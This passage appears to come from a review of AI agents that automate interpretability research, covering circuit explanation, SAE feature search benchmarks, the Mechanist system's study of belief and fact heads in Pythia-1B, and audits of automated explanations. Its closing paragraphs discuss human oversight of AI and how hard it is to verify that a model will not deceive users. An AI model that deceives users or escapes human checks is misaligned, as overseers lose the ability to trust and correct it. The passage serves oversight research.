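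Most failures came from poorly designed tests, code that didn't run or hypotheses that the agents never resolved. In a circuit from Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, one agent correctly explained eight of the ten components. The agents received each circuit ready-made, so these results don't show that they could have found the circuits themselves.

Finding the right feature is a separate problem. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the feature for each of 20 concepts among 131,072 SAE features in Gemma-2-9B. The best agent scored 92.9 at separating texts about the concept from similar texts, while features selected by experts scored 98.9. The gap was larger for steering the model towards the concept, where the best scores were 31.5 for the agents and 57.8 for the experts. The agents often misread their measurements, but the steering gap also partly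 reflects the experiment's design, because the agents could measure only activations during the search and could not test steering.

Other agents carry out whole studies. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and checks the results, while people set the objectives. In one study, the system examined how language models separate facts from other people's beliefs. For example, if a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey, the model should be able to say both where James thinks the final is and where it really is.

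In Pythia-1B, the system identified one attention head that mattered for reporting the belief and three that mattered for reporting the fact.

| Heads removed | Accuracy on what James believes | Accuracy on the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The belief head | Fell from 0.86 to 0.34 | 0.71 |
| The three fact heads | Rose to 1.00 | Fell from 0.78 to 0.21 |

The rise to 1.00 suggests that the three fact heads normally make the model less likely to repeat what the prompt says. The system also tracked the heads through pretraining and found that the ability to report beliefs appeared first. Researchers used to do this kind of study by hand. It still has the usual limitations of ablations.

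It is also hard to tell whether an agent has discovered an explanation or remembered it. Khan and colleagues left out the well-known names circuit because the agents might have read about it in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns more generally that agreement with human-written explanations can hide deeper problems.

Barez and colleagues recommend that experts check a random sample of automated explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones other checks have flagged. For a million features, the experts would have to review 50,000 explanations. If 2% of the explanations were wrong, the sample would give a good estimate of the error rate but leave about 19,000 mistakes in the explanations the experts didn't review. An agent that repeats the same mistake is also more dangerous than many people who make different ones.

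The Alignment Research Center would accept an explanation that only an algorithm can use, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope for explanations that people can understand. Simon and colleagues argue that people need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems, unless they trust the systems to oversee themselves. They also expect people to remain involved in the main discoveries, although systems like Mechanist already leave less of the work to people.

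An explanation that nobody can follow could still be useful if people can check what it implies. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues, for example, use an explanation of a model to guarantee a level of accuracy. A computer could check such a proof, and a person would only need to understand the guarantee. This is much harder for a claim such as "this model will not deceive its users", because someone would first have to define deception precisely enough for a computer to check.
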